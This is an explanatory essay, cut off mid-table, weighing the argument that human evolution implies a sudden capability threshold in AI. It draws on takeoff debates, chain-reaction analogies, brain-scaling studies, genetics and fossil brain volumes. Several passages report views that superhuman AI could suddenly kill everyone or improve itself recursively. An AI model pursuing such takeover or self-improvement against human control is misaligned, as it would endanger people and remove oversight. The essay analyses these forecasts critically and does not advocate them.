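# Human evolution and cumulative culture as an analogy for a generality threshold in AI

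## The argument from human evolution to a threshold in AI

The argument from human evolution uses a comparison between humans and chimpanzees to suggest that artificial intelligence could become powerful suddenly. The two lines separated only a few million years ago and their brains have the same main parts, yet humans have spread over the whole planet and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still live in a belt of African forest and savanna. Some writers on AI infer that a modest, gradual change in a mind can produce an enormous change in what it can do to the world. If so, AI developers might see steady improvement for years and then a sudden jump in power. Critics reply that natural selection works so differently from engineering that the human case is a poor guide. The disagreement matters for planning because a gradual rise would give governments and companies weaker systems to learn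 from first.

Biologists call every species on the human side of the split a hominin (older AI texts use "hominid"). The dates below are rounded, and those for the split and for fire are the least certain.

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 6 to 7 million years ago |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million years ago |
| Use of fire | 1 million years ago |
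| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago |
| Farming | 9000 BC |

### Five premises

In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The hominin brain changed little.
2. Human power over the world rose quickly, and far out of proportion to the change in the brain.
3. The cause was a threshold, either in generality (the ability to handle many kinds of problem, including kinds for which selection never prepared the animal) or in the accumulation of culture.
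4. That threshold belongs to minds in general, and not just to the path evolution took.
5. AI systems have not already passed it, or they face another one like it.

The conclusion is that smooth progress in AI may precede an abrupt rise in its power.

One known leap shows that leaps can happen, but it is weak evidence that they are likely. The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives a careful version of the inference. Evolution moves in small steps because the details of reproduction limit how much can change between generations. If such a process produces a rapid change in outcome, then the space of possible minds probably has places where a small change in design produces a large change in outcome, and AI developers could reach one too. The essay concludes that this is small but positive evidence for sudden change. Even that conclusion depends on premise 4, which the AI alignment researcher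 Paul Christiano disputes. He attributes the leap to evolution not having selected for technology or culture until late.

One difficulty with premise 1 is that "little" needs a standard of comparison. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Whether that is a small change depends on whether one compares it with the growth of other organs, the time available, or the size of the effect.

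Premises 4 and 5 are also hard to defend together. If the threshold was language, it is plausibly one that any mind would meet, which supports premise 4. But AI systems that learn from human text have had language from early on, which weakens premise 5. A threshold specific to some detail of primate brains would have the opposite problem. Defending both premises requires a feature that is general enough to matter for machines and that machines still lack.

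### Inputs, ability and power

People in this debate often confuse three quantities, all of which they call "progress". Inputs are what goes into a mind, such as brain tissue for an animal or computing power for an AI system. Cognitive ability is what the mind can learn and work out. Power is what it can then do to the world. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* lists several measures that writers swap between, including skill at a game, growth in economic output, and how easily a system could dominate the world. Smooth improvement at a game is only weak evidence that a system's ability to dominate the world would also grow smoothly.

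Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the argument's best-known defender. He bases much of his case on this distinction in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript that opens with his comments on an essay by Christiano. He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He thought Christiano was relying on an intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. In response, he asked where one could find the primate that drives a car with only ten times the accident rate of a human driver.

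The argument does not depend on the 95% figure, which is not a measurement because there is no unit of brain technology. Getting from brain tissue to spaceflight takes two conversions, from inputs to ability and from ability to power. In either one, a small increase could produce a large gain, or increases could produce little for a while. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccine design, where cutting the design time from a day to an hour achieves almost nothing because trials and regulation take up the rest of the time. He thinks AI could keep improving with little visible effect until a system could get around such obstacles.

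### Size, design and culture

Writers who accept premise 3 often mean different things by it.

In the size version of the argument, a brain three to four times larger produced the leap. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, considers what this would imply for AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) If size is the main relevant difference between humans and their relatives, then adding hardware to an AI system should improve it disproportionately. AI Impacts replies that if developers could make large gains cheaply by adding hardware, they would have bought it already, and would be running enormous machines by the time they reached any given level of ability. A jump would then occur only if the chance to use more hardware appeared suddenly, and AI Impacts knew of no particular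 reason to expect that.

In the design version of the argument, a few changes to how the brain works produced the leap. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) sketched how one improvement might have led to the next. Modelling other individuals led to better self-modelling, which supported recursion, which made language possible, and language brought politics, in which outwitting rivals was an advantage. He called the sequence a guess and said that its order is hard to recover from the fossil record. He used it to illustrate a general pattern in which selection works at a constant rate, but each step happens to put another useful step within reach. In his 2013 report on returns to intelligence, he similarly interpreted the growth of the brain as a sign that better wiring had made extra tissue more worth having. In 2021 he argued more compactly that natural selection works by adding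 genes, and not very many of them, so if humans gained command of so many new domains at once, some small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to bring that about.

In the culture version of the argument, the leap came when culture began to accumulate without limit. Cumulative culture is socially learned skill or knowledge that people improve over generations beyond what any one person could invent. AI Impacts raises this possibility when it doubts that humans succeeded because of vastly better individual intelligence rather than better group intelligence, which innovations such as language made possible. If so, individuals on either side of the threshold might differ very little in ability, but that small difference would produce a large difference in power.

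In practice, writers mix the versions. Yudkowsky combines a design threshold with a later cultural stage. He holds that brains which selection had shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. In his account, people also needed some further mental techniques, but these required no new brain hardware, so people could learn them far faster than genes change. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* also describes a purely cultural chain, in which farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.

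The distinction between the versions still matters because evidence about one may have no bearing on another. If brain volume rose slowly, with no late spurt, that would count against the size version but not the culture version. The versions also suggest different things to watch in AI: computing power for size, a new architecture or training method for design, and the way systems store and pass on what they learn for culture. AI Impacts lists some questions that would help decide between them, including whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular cognitive measures, and how much of human success comes from sharing innovations across a population.

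### The chain reaction

A threshold effect is a large change in outcome that occurs when a small, smooth change pushes a quantity past a critical value. The standard example is a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists track this process with the multiplication factor k. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

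Start with a single neutron. On average it yields k neutrons, those yield k² in the next generation, and so on. If k is below 1, the series has a finite sum:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 10 neutrons at k = 0.90 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 1.01 the formula no longer applies because the sum has no limit. Each generation is 1% larger than the last, so the hundredth has about 2.7 neutrons and the thousandth about 21,000. (A real reaction stops growing when the fuel runs down or the material blows apart.) Raising k by 0.09 multiplies the total by ten, and raising it by another 0.02 removes the limit, even though neutrons still split atoms in the same way.

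The example also shows what warning of a threshold can look like. The same expression governs a reactor with a steady outside supply of neutrons. With k at 0.6 and 100 new neutrons per generation, the level settles at 250, or 2.5 times the supply, according to *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, part of a US Department of Energy training handbook. This multiple grows increasingly fast as k nears 1. It has no finite value at the critical point, so operators plot its inverse, which falls to zero there, according to Integrated Publishing's copy of the handbook. They can extend the line to predict the threshold before reaching it.

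Enrico Fermi predicted a threshold of this kind in Chicago in December 1942. His team was stacking layers of graphite and uranium, and he had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, between layers 56 and 57. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* recounts how Fermi marked on the chart where the trace would level off each time the control rod was pulled out further. At the last stage, he announced that it would not level off. The first critical reaction had a k of 1.0006. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been dangerously wrong.

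But the neutron count in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes, and he let it run for twenty-eight minutes, which was slow enough for people to stand and watch. Crossing a threshold makes something grow instead of dying away, but the speed of growth depends on how far past the threshold it is and how long each cycle takes. So premise 3 alone does not show that power would rise abruptly. That conclusion needs a further argument about the speed of growth.

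A commenter under the 2008 post objected instead that Fermi had used a well-tested model to identify layer 57 in advance, whereas Yudkowsky was only pointing out that surprises happen. A more sympathetic commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a mathematical or physical model to quantify his prediction. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy to self-improving AI inexact, because uranium repeats the same event, but a programmer cannot apply the same improvement twice to the same line of code. Each cycle of self-improvement therefore requires a new improvement.

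### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effect on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Kokotajlo summarises it in a historical study for AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Christiano proposed a test based on economic output, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling arrives without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff by this test involves rapid growth, since output that doubles in four years grows at about 19% a year, while at 3% a year a doubling takes more than two decades.

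Kokotajlo asked whether the economy had ever grown fast by the same ratio, doubling in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the start of farming, with no doubling in the preceding 24,000 years. Estimates for such early dates are sparse, and Kokotajlo considers the farming case less certain. Still, the nearest thing to a fast takeoff in the economic record took thousands of years and came long after human brains had reached their present size.

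Christiano's test measures only economic power. Yudkowsky objects that it cannot express his expectation that the economy will grow at an ordinary rate of about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a milder problem. If AI is a small part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, total output barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything, then rises sharply. The test would return "fast" even though the technology had improved gradually.

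*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* opens by distinguishing discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that puts some measure well above what its past trend predicted, and the group measures its size by how many years the trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Chess programs had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. Discontinuities of more than ten years seem to be rare in technology, and the group had verified around five. It excludes cases in which a measure merely rises from zero, such as the number of scooters of a given brand on the first day of production. A feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one a little quicker is not strictly a discontinuity by this definition, although people living through it might find the difference hard to notice.

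### The argument as Yudkowsky and Soares put it in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its online supplement includes a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a question they answer with "Probably." METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had found roughly exponential growth over several years. They grant that such a regular curve could be reassuring, but respond with the neutron example and then compare humans with chimpanzees. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans, but say the main difference in gross anatomy is size.

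The argument so far is about size. In a note, they add that AI models can grow by a factor of three or four very quickly. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That thousandfold growth equals five or six successive enlargements on the scale of the one from chimpanzee brain to human brain. Parameters are not equivalent to brain tissue, and the threshold could lie at a larger size, but the figures do mean that tripling a model's size has no special effect at an arbitrary starting point.

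Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans may have crossed the threshold because of communication, a grasp of abstract concepts that made communication valuable, something nobody has thought of, or a combination of factors that worked only once each was good enough. They no longer rely on size here, and they assert premise 3 without choosing a version of it.

They also concede that hominin brains changed gradually, getting slightly bigger and slightly better a step at a time. This does little harm to the argument, which needs a jump in power but not in anatomy, and it means that a smooth series of skulls is no objection. A more serious concession is that AI systems had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, so the developments that transformed human life may not act as thresholds for AI at all. This gives up the most natural reading of premise 5 and leaves its second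 half, that AI faces some other threshold of the same kind. The candidates they offer are long-term memory and continuous learning, in which AI systems lag behind early hominins, and the point at which AIs can build smarter AIs. The case for that last candidate rests on the general behaviour of feedback loops and doesn't depend on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

Their largest concession is that their wider argument, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a threshold. It requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter for deciding when to act. They write that waiting until AI slightly exceeds every human at every mental task would be like watching early hominins make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon.

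They have nothing that corresponds to Fermi's k. They acknowledge that nobody knows what changed in human brains to cross the threshold, so nobody can tell how near a current AI system is to it. They take this ignorance as a reason to act early. That is a fair reason for someone who already gives premises 3 and 4 a decent chance of being true, but not knowing where a threshold lies is no evidence that one exists.

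## How much the brain changed, and how fast

The hominin brain grew a great deal in volume. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average brain volume of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for living humans, a ratio of about 3.3. Premise 1, that the brain changed little, can therefore hold only for something other than volume, such as the brain's structure or the number of genetic changes behind it.

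### Human and chimpanzee brains

The best support for premise 1 comes from counting cells. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel breaks brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in a sample. Among primates, the number of neurons rises predictably with brain mass. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 paper from her group, reports that the human brain fits every scaling rule the group had found for primates. It has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected volumes of grey and white matter in the cortex. Its ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also ordinary, and some other primates have a higher one. Only its total number of neurons is remarkable. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review of brain development, calls the human brain a "linearly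 scaled-up primate brain" and reports that it has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

If this is right, hominins needed no new brain plan to reach their present brain size. The Herculano-Houzel group suggests that energy limits how many neurons other apes can have, and that human ancestors found a way to feed more of them.

Herculano-Houzel's estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is widely cited, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Total neurons are also a poor guide to ability across distant species. An African elephant's brain is three times the size of a human brain and has 257 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.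 That leaves about 6 billion for everything else. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* estimates that the cortex alone has 12 to 16 billion neurons in humans and 6 to 11 billion in whales and elephants. The size version of the argument is therefore stronger when it is based on cortical neurons rather than volume. Pilot whales are still a problem for it, because Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) counted more cortical neurons in them than humans have.

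Rules about cell numbers also leave out how the cells connect. James Rilling and colleagues (2008) compared brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques and found that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking frontal and temporal regions, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans. According to *The shape of the human language-ready brain*, development also differs, with the braincases of human and chimpanzee infants beginning to change shape in different ways directly after birth. In the first year of life, the parietal region (the upper back of the brain) and the cerebellum expand relative to the rest of the brain in humans but not in chimpanzees.

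Some developmental differences are much older than *Homo sapiens*. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* estimates that newborn australopiths, the small-brained hominins of 4 to 1.5 million years ago, had brains of about 180 ml, compared with 150 ml for newborn chimpanzees. But a young *Australopithecus afarensis* from Dikika in Ethiopia had the brain volume of a chimpanzee of the same age. By the time of *Homo erectus*, brain growth after birth was approaching the modern human pattern.

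"Scaled-up" is a fair description of the human brain's cell counts, but it leaves out other changes, such as a longer fibre bundle and a different growth schedule. Nobody has a common unit for adding up such changes, so the claim that there were few design changes remains a judgement.

### What the genetic differences amount to

The popular figure that humans and chimpanzees share 98 or 99% of their DNA covers only the DNA that researchers can line up between the two species. The chimpanzee genome paper of 2005 reported that 1.23% of 2.4 billion aligned DNA letters differed. *MUMmer4*, a paper on alignment software, later lined up 2.78 billion letters and found that 1.93% differed. It attributes the rise partly to the extra DNA and partly to a different method, since the 2005 team may have counted fewer small insertions and deletions (places where one species has letters that the other lacks).

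The human sequence in the later comparison had 3.09 billion letters, so about 10% of it had no match in the chimpanzee sequence. Counting all of the unmatched part as different would raise the total difference to nearly 12%. This would be an overestimate, because the chimpanzee sequence was still rough and a failed match could be due to assembly errors.

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, removed much of that uncertainty. They sequenced a chimpanzee, a bonobo, a gorilla, two species of orangutan and a siamang (a kind of gibbon), and 215 of the 290 chromosomes had no gaps from end to end. Earlier comparisons had left out the most repetitive and changeable regions, which include long stretches of duplicated DNA. Some of these stretches hold gene families that only one lineage has. Such a gene may have no single counterpart in the other species, so a letter-by-letter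 percentage is a poor way to compare it.

The answer also depends on whose genomes we compare. A difference between one human and one chimpanzee may not hold for all humans, so *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* (2025) compared eight human sequences with twelve from other apes.

None of these percentages measures change in the brain. Even 1.93% of 2.78 billion letters is more than 50 million. Most of those differences probably don't affect the brain, but a single changed letter in the right place can have a large effect on it. So neither the low percentage nor the high one is evidence for or against Premise 1.

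Experiments on single genes are more informative. ARHGAP11B arose on the human line from a partial copy of an older gene. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues (2015) switched it on in mouse embryos and saw more of the dividing cells that produce cortical neurons. Some of the normally smooth mouse brains began to fold. When Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) put the gene into marmoset fetuses, the cortex grew larger and developed folds. NOTCH2NL is a small family of genes that work in humans but not in chimpanzees. Ian Fiddes and colleagues (2018) and Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues (2018) found that these genes keep neuron-producing cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons, which raises the eventual number of neurons.

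The gene NOVA1 changed at a later stage of evolution. In nearly all living people, its protein differs by one amino acid from the Neanderthal version. Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues (2021) edited the Neanderthal version into human stem cells and grew organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue. These were smaller and rougher than organoids with the modern version. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues disputed the finding, arguing that unintended effects of the editing might explain it. In 2025 Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues gave mice the modern human version, and the animals' calls changed.

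These experiments show that one gene can alter how many neurons a cortex makes, or how an animal vocalises, but not what the gene did in a hominin. An organoid has no body or behaviour, and the marmosets never reached birth, so nobody could test whether a larger cortex made them more capable. Timing is also a problem, because the duplication behind ARHGAP11B seems to be about five million years old, and hominin brains stayed close to ape size for roughly another three million years. However, a later mutation may have given the protein its present effect.

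A small genetic change can also produce a large change in the brain. Cortical neurons descend from dividing cells. If all of those cells divide one extra time, the number of neurons doubles, so tripling it takes fewer than two extra rounds. A handful of mutations that prolong one stage of growth could therefore triple the size of the brain, which would then need far more food and make birth harder. Extra copies of existing DNA might have a similar effect. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposed in 2014 that repeated copying of the DNA for one protein segment drove much of the growth in neuron number among monkeys, apes and humans. Yudkowsky argues from the small number of added genes, which is evidence that the genome changed little but doesn't establish that the brain did. Similarly, an engineer can triple the size of an AI model, at great expense, by changing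 one number in a settings file.

### Brain volume in the fossil record

Brains do not fossilise, so palaeoanthropologists measure the volume of the skull cavity, called the endocranial volume, as a close proxy for brain size. A cast of the cavity, called an endocast, also shows the brain's outer shape and traces of its surface folds, but not its internal structure. The averages below come from Tattersall and colleagues, and the dates are approximate.

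| Hominin | Date | Average volume (ml) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5 to 4.3 million years ago | 300–350 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million years ago | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 to 1.5 million years ago | 825 | 4 |
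| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years ago | 512 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 years ago | 426 | 1 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Upper Palaeolithic | 50,000 to 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

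The earliest hominins had slightly smaller brains than living chimpanzees, and brain size changed very little for more than half of the seven million years of hominin evolution. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, which used 193 fossils, finds only a very slow increase until about two million years ago. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, published in July 2026, accounts for body size and finds that australopiths had the brain size expected of apes their size. It dates the start of the steep rise somewhat earlier, to the appearance of *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago.

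The brain grew slowly from one generation to the next. Its volume rose from 446 to 1,499 ml over three million years, or about 111,000 generations of 27 years each. The average increase per generation was around 0.001%, which is a hundredth of a millilitre for a one-litre brain.

### Gradual or stepwise growth

Because human brains grew gradually, a threshold remains a possible explanation for the rise in human power. If brains had tripled in a sudden burst just before that rise, no threshold would be needed to explain it.

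Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, looked for a gradual trend in brain size using skulls from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago. They grouped the skulls into 200,000-year bins and fitted six models to the average brain sizes. The three simplest models were a steady trend, a random walk and stasis (no lasting change). The other three began with stasis and then switched to a new level, a random walk or a trend. The steady trend fitted best by a wide margin, and every bin's average fell within the range it predicted.

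However, a group's average brain size can rise without brains growing in any one lineage. Suppose one hominin lineage has 500 ml brains and another has 700 ml brains, for an average of 600 ml. The first dies out, the second grows to 720 ml, and a new one appears at 880 ml. The average is now 800 ml. Of the 200 ml rise, 100 ml came from the extinction, 80 ml from the new lineage and only 20 ml from growth within a lineage. Du and colleagues divided up the increase in the fossil record in the same way, using 300,000-year bins. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the total if they sorted the fossils into few species and 64% if they sorted them into many. Most of the rest came from the arrival of larger-brained *Homo* and the disappearance of smaller-brained australopiths.

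Du and colleagues asked how fast ordinary natural selection could have enlarged the brain. Their formula for proportional growth is (1 + *eβ*)^*t*, where *β* is the strength of selection, *e* is how readily the trait responds to selection and *t* is the number of generations. With a typical *β* of 0.28, an *e* of 0.006% and 11,110 generations, the brain grows by a factor of 1.2 in 300,000 years. At that constant rate it would triple in about 1.8 million years. Within fossil lineages, brains grew less than the formula predicts in every interval except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains came in episodes, with stasis or random drift between them. They also infer that the fossils are too widely spaced to show the individual episodes.

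Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used a larger sample of 285 skulls and adjusted for body mass. To allow for uncertain dates, disputed species labels and competing family trees, they ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data paired with 1,000 trees. They found that brains grew over time within species, but found no separate trend from one species to the next. Growth was also faster in more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals. They consider this consistent with a feedback loop between brain size and something such as social life, technology or language. However, 184 of the 285 skulls had no associated body mass, so they drew values from the known range for each species, a source of error that Du and colleagues had avoided by using brain volume alone.

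Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) also found evidence of acceleration. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, they compared four models of hominin brain size relative to body size, using a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better. The model with both a trend and acceleration scored best, at −23.38, compared with −14.58 for a random walk. A model with acceleration alone scored −21.93, which is too close to the best score to rule it out.

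Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, interprets a similar record as periods of growth separated by stasis. Using 100,000-year bins, he finds that brain size stayed relatively stable from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, was stable again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Du and colleagues' data end 0.5 million years ago, so they include little of his last phase.

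Tattersall and colleagues go further and argue that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. They see no consistent growth in East Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. In Java, average volume did rise, from 917 ml at Sangiran to 986 ml at Sambungmacan and 1,148 ml at the much later site of Ngandong. But they note that the trend within *Homo erectus* fades if the Ngandong people were a separate species. On this point, the disagreement with Püschel and colleagues is partly about how to divide the fossils into species, so measuring the same skulls more precisely will not settle it.

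Measurement is still a problem. Researchers measured a skull from Ngawi, Java, at 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by digital scan. That 10% difference is half the change Du and colleagues expected from selection over 300,000 years. Before 2.6 million years ago, the dates are too uncertain to show how much of the growth occurred within lineages. Several early species have only one measurable skull. A species' first known skull is almost certainly younger than the species, so an apparent jump in brain size when a species appears could be the end of a long rise that left no fossils.

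Still, no one in this dispute has found a leap from an ape-sized brain to a human-sized one. Gingerich's shorter growth phase lasted half a million years, or about 18,000 generations. A faster burst could have gone undetected within a single bin, but it would account for only part of the total growth, alongside many other episodes. The evidence supports the slow change that the argument requires, although the total enlargement was still large, at threefold.

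### Shape changed after size had levelled off

The design version of the argument does not depend on brain volume, and one late change in brain shape might fit it. Living people have round brains, while Neanderthals had brains of similar volume in a longer, lower braincase. To find out when this difference arose, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), used scans of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls to make virtual endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the braincase. They placed hundreds of matching points on each endocast and compared its shape with those of present-day people.

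The oldest skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Two of them had brain volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, more than today's average, but their endocasts were long like a Neanderthal's. Later skulls were progressively rounder. According to Neubauer's account of the study, *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, only fossils younger than 35,000 years have the full modern shape. Skulls from Israel and Tanzania that are about 100,000 years old don't have it, although most researchers call them anatomically modern.

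A gap in the dates of the skulls makes it hard to tell how fast the brain changed. According to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four skulls were between 120,000 and 115,000 years old and the next ones were 36,000 years old or younger, so the last part of the change could have taken all of the time in between or a small part of it. New samples can also change the conclusions quickly. In 2014, *Functional craniology and brain evolution* described the round braincase as a discrete feature of *Homo sapiens*, with no known extinct species in between. By 2018, Neubauer and colleagues had found intermediate shapes within *Homo sapiens* itself.

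It is much less clear what the rounding meant for thought. Some researchers attribute the rounding to smaller faces below a large brain, but Neubauer replies that modern faces and large brains both came long before it. The bulging areas are the parietal region and the cerebellum, which also expand in human infants while the brain is forming its early connections. He infers that some change in early brain development was important, and he notes that signs of modern behaviour accumulated gradually over a similar period. He also grants that endocasts do not show the brain's internal organisation, and that brain functions need not have changed because the shape did. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes work on 115 endocasts of modern adults, whose shape varied with age, probably because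 the membranes and veins around the brain had changed and not because the brain itself had shrunk.

The rounding could therefore be the small, late modification that the design version requires. But it appears to have been gradual at the available resolution, and nobody has linked it to a particular ability.

### Small brains, large brains and the size version

The idea that a larger brain produced the leap makes two predictions that don't hold up well: hominins with small brains should have been left far behind, and those with large brains should have made the leap.

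*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, at the same time as the people of Jebel Irhoud, with a brain of 465 to 560 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 426 ml, barely larger than a chimpanzee's, some 100,000 years ago. Both species had small bodies, so their brains were less unusual for their body size than the raw volumes suggest. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that either belongs in the genus *Homo* and think that both lineages probably kept an early ratio of brain to body size. Püschel and colleagues checked whether the two species distorted their results and found no substantial change. The trend toward larger brains was general, but some lineages could stay outside it for a very long time.

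Archaeologists have found stone tools in the same cave deposits as *H. floresiensis*, so an ape-sized brain was apparently enough for some toolmaking. Lee Berger and colleagues claim that *H. naledi* buried its dead, but other archaeologists dispute that the evidence shows burial. If the claim held up, it would be the strongest evidence in the record that elaborate behaviour doesn't depend on brain size, but it is too uncertain to rely on much at present. The two species also don't refute the size version outright. Neither did anything resembling what later humans did, so a large brain could still be necessary for the leap.

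Neanderthals are the harder problem because they test whether a large brain is enough. The 25 adults in Tattersall and colleagues' sample have an average brain size of 1,415 ml, with a range of 1,172 to 1,740 ml. Ten of them, mostly later individuals, average 1,567 ml, compared with 1,499 ml for Upper Palaeolithic *Homo sapiens*. Yet Neanderthals died out without farming or cities. One possible reply is that *Homo sapiens* had no farms or cities at that date either, and Neanderthals might have built them had they survived. On this view, a large brain could still be a precondition for the rise in power, but something later caused it.

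Fossils from China have added to the difficulty. The Harbin skull, about 146,000 years old, had a brain volume of 1,420 ml. In 2025 Qiaomei Fu and colleagues used proteins and mitochondrial DNA to identify it as Denisovan, from an extinct population that researchers had known mainly from DNA and a few fragments. Püschel and colleagues had left Denisovans out of their brain-size models because they had no skull to measure. Also in 2025, Xiaobo Feng and colleagues digitally rebuilt a crushed skull from Yunxian, about a million years old, and placed it on the same branch as Harbin. If they are right, the ancestors of *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and Denisovans had separated by then, earlier than most genetic estimates, and much of the increase in brain size happened separately in each line.

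Tattersall and colleagues had already argued, on older evidence, that brains enlarged independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. A single lucky mutation is a poor explanation for growth that happened repeatedly. The repeated growth also means that several populations had brains as large as ours, though only one went on to transform the planet.

Brain growth doesn't reliably show that selection favored larger brains. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brain size triples without direct selection for it, because it is developmentally linked to traits involved in female fertility. Other causes may have operated in real hominins, but the result weakens Yudkowsky's 2013 argument, which inferred from brain growth that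 better wiring had made extra brain tissue worthwhile.

More recently, human brains have shrunk. The average brain today is about 170 ml, or 11%, smaller than in the Upper Palaeolithic. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that symbolic thinking did more with less tissue, so large brains used energy unnecessarily. That explanation is speculative, and the date of the shrinkage is also uncertain. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) tested a model based on energy use against the fossils and obtained a loss of only about 20 grams, beginning around 180,000 years ago. Fossil measurements indicate a larger drop within the last 10,000 years, which would mean that brains were shrinking while people built farms, cities and rockets.

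## How fast tools and behaviour changed

Premise 2, that human power rose quickly and far out of proportion to the change in the brain, fits the archaeological record well from the start of farming, but badly before that. Hominins made stone tools for more than three million years before anyone planted a crop, and for most of that time they kept the same basic designs for hundreds of thousands of years at a time.

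Most of the evidence is chipped stone, because wood, hide and string usually rot. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, notes that stone tools are the only source of information on technology that covers the whole of hominin evolution. They give a narrow view of behaviour, since a group with clever snares and extensive knowledge of plants could leave behind the same flakes as a group with neither.

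### Three million years of stone tools

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the dates of the main African stone tool traditions. The last column below gives the time between each development and the next, although older kinds of tool often stayed in use alongside newer ones.

| Development | Earliest known date | Time until the next |
|---|---|---|
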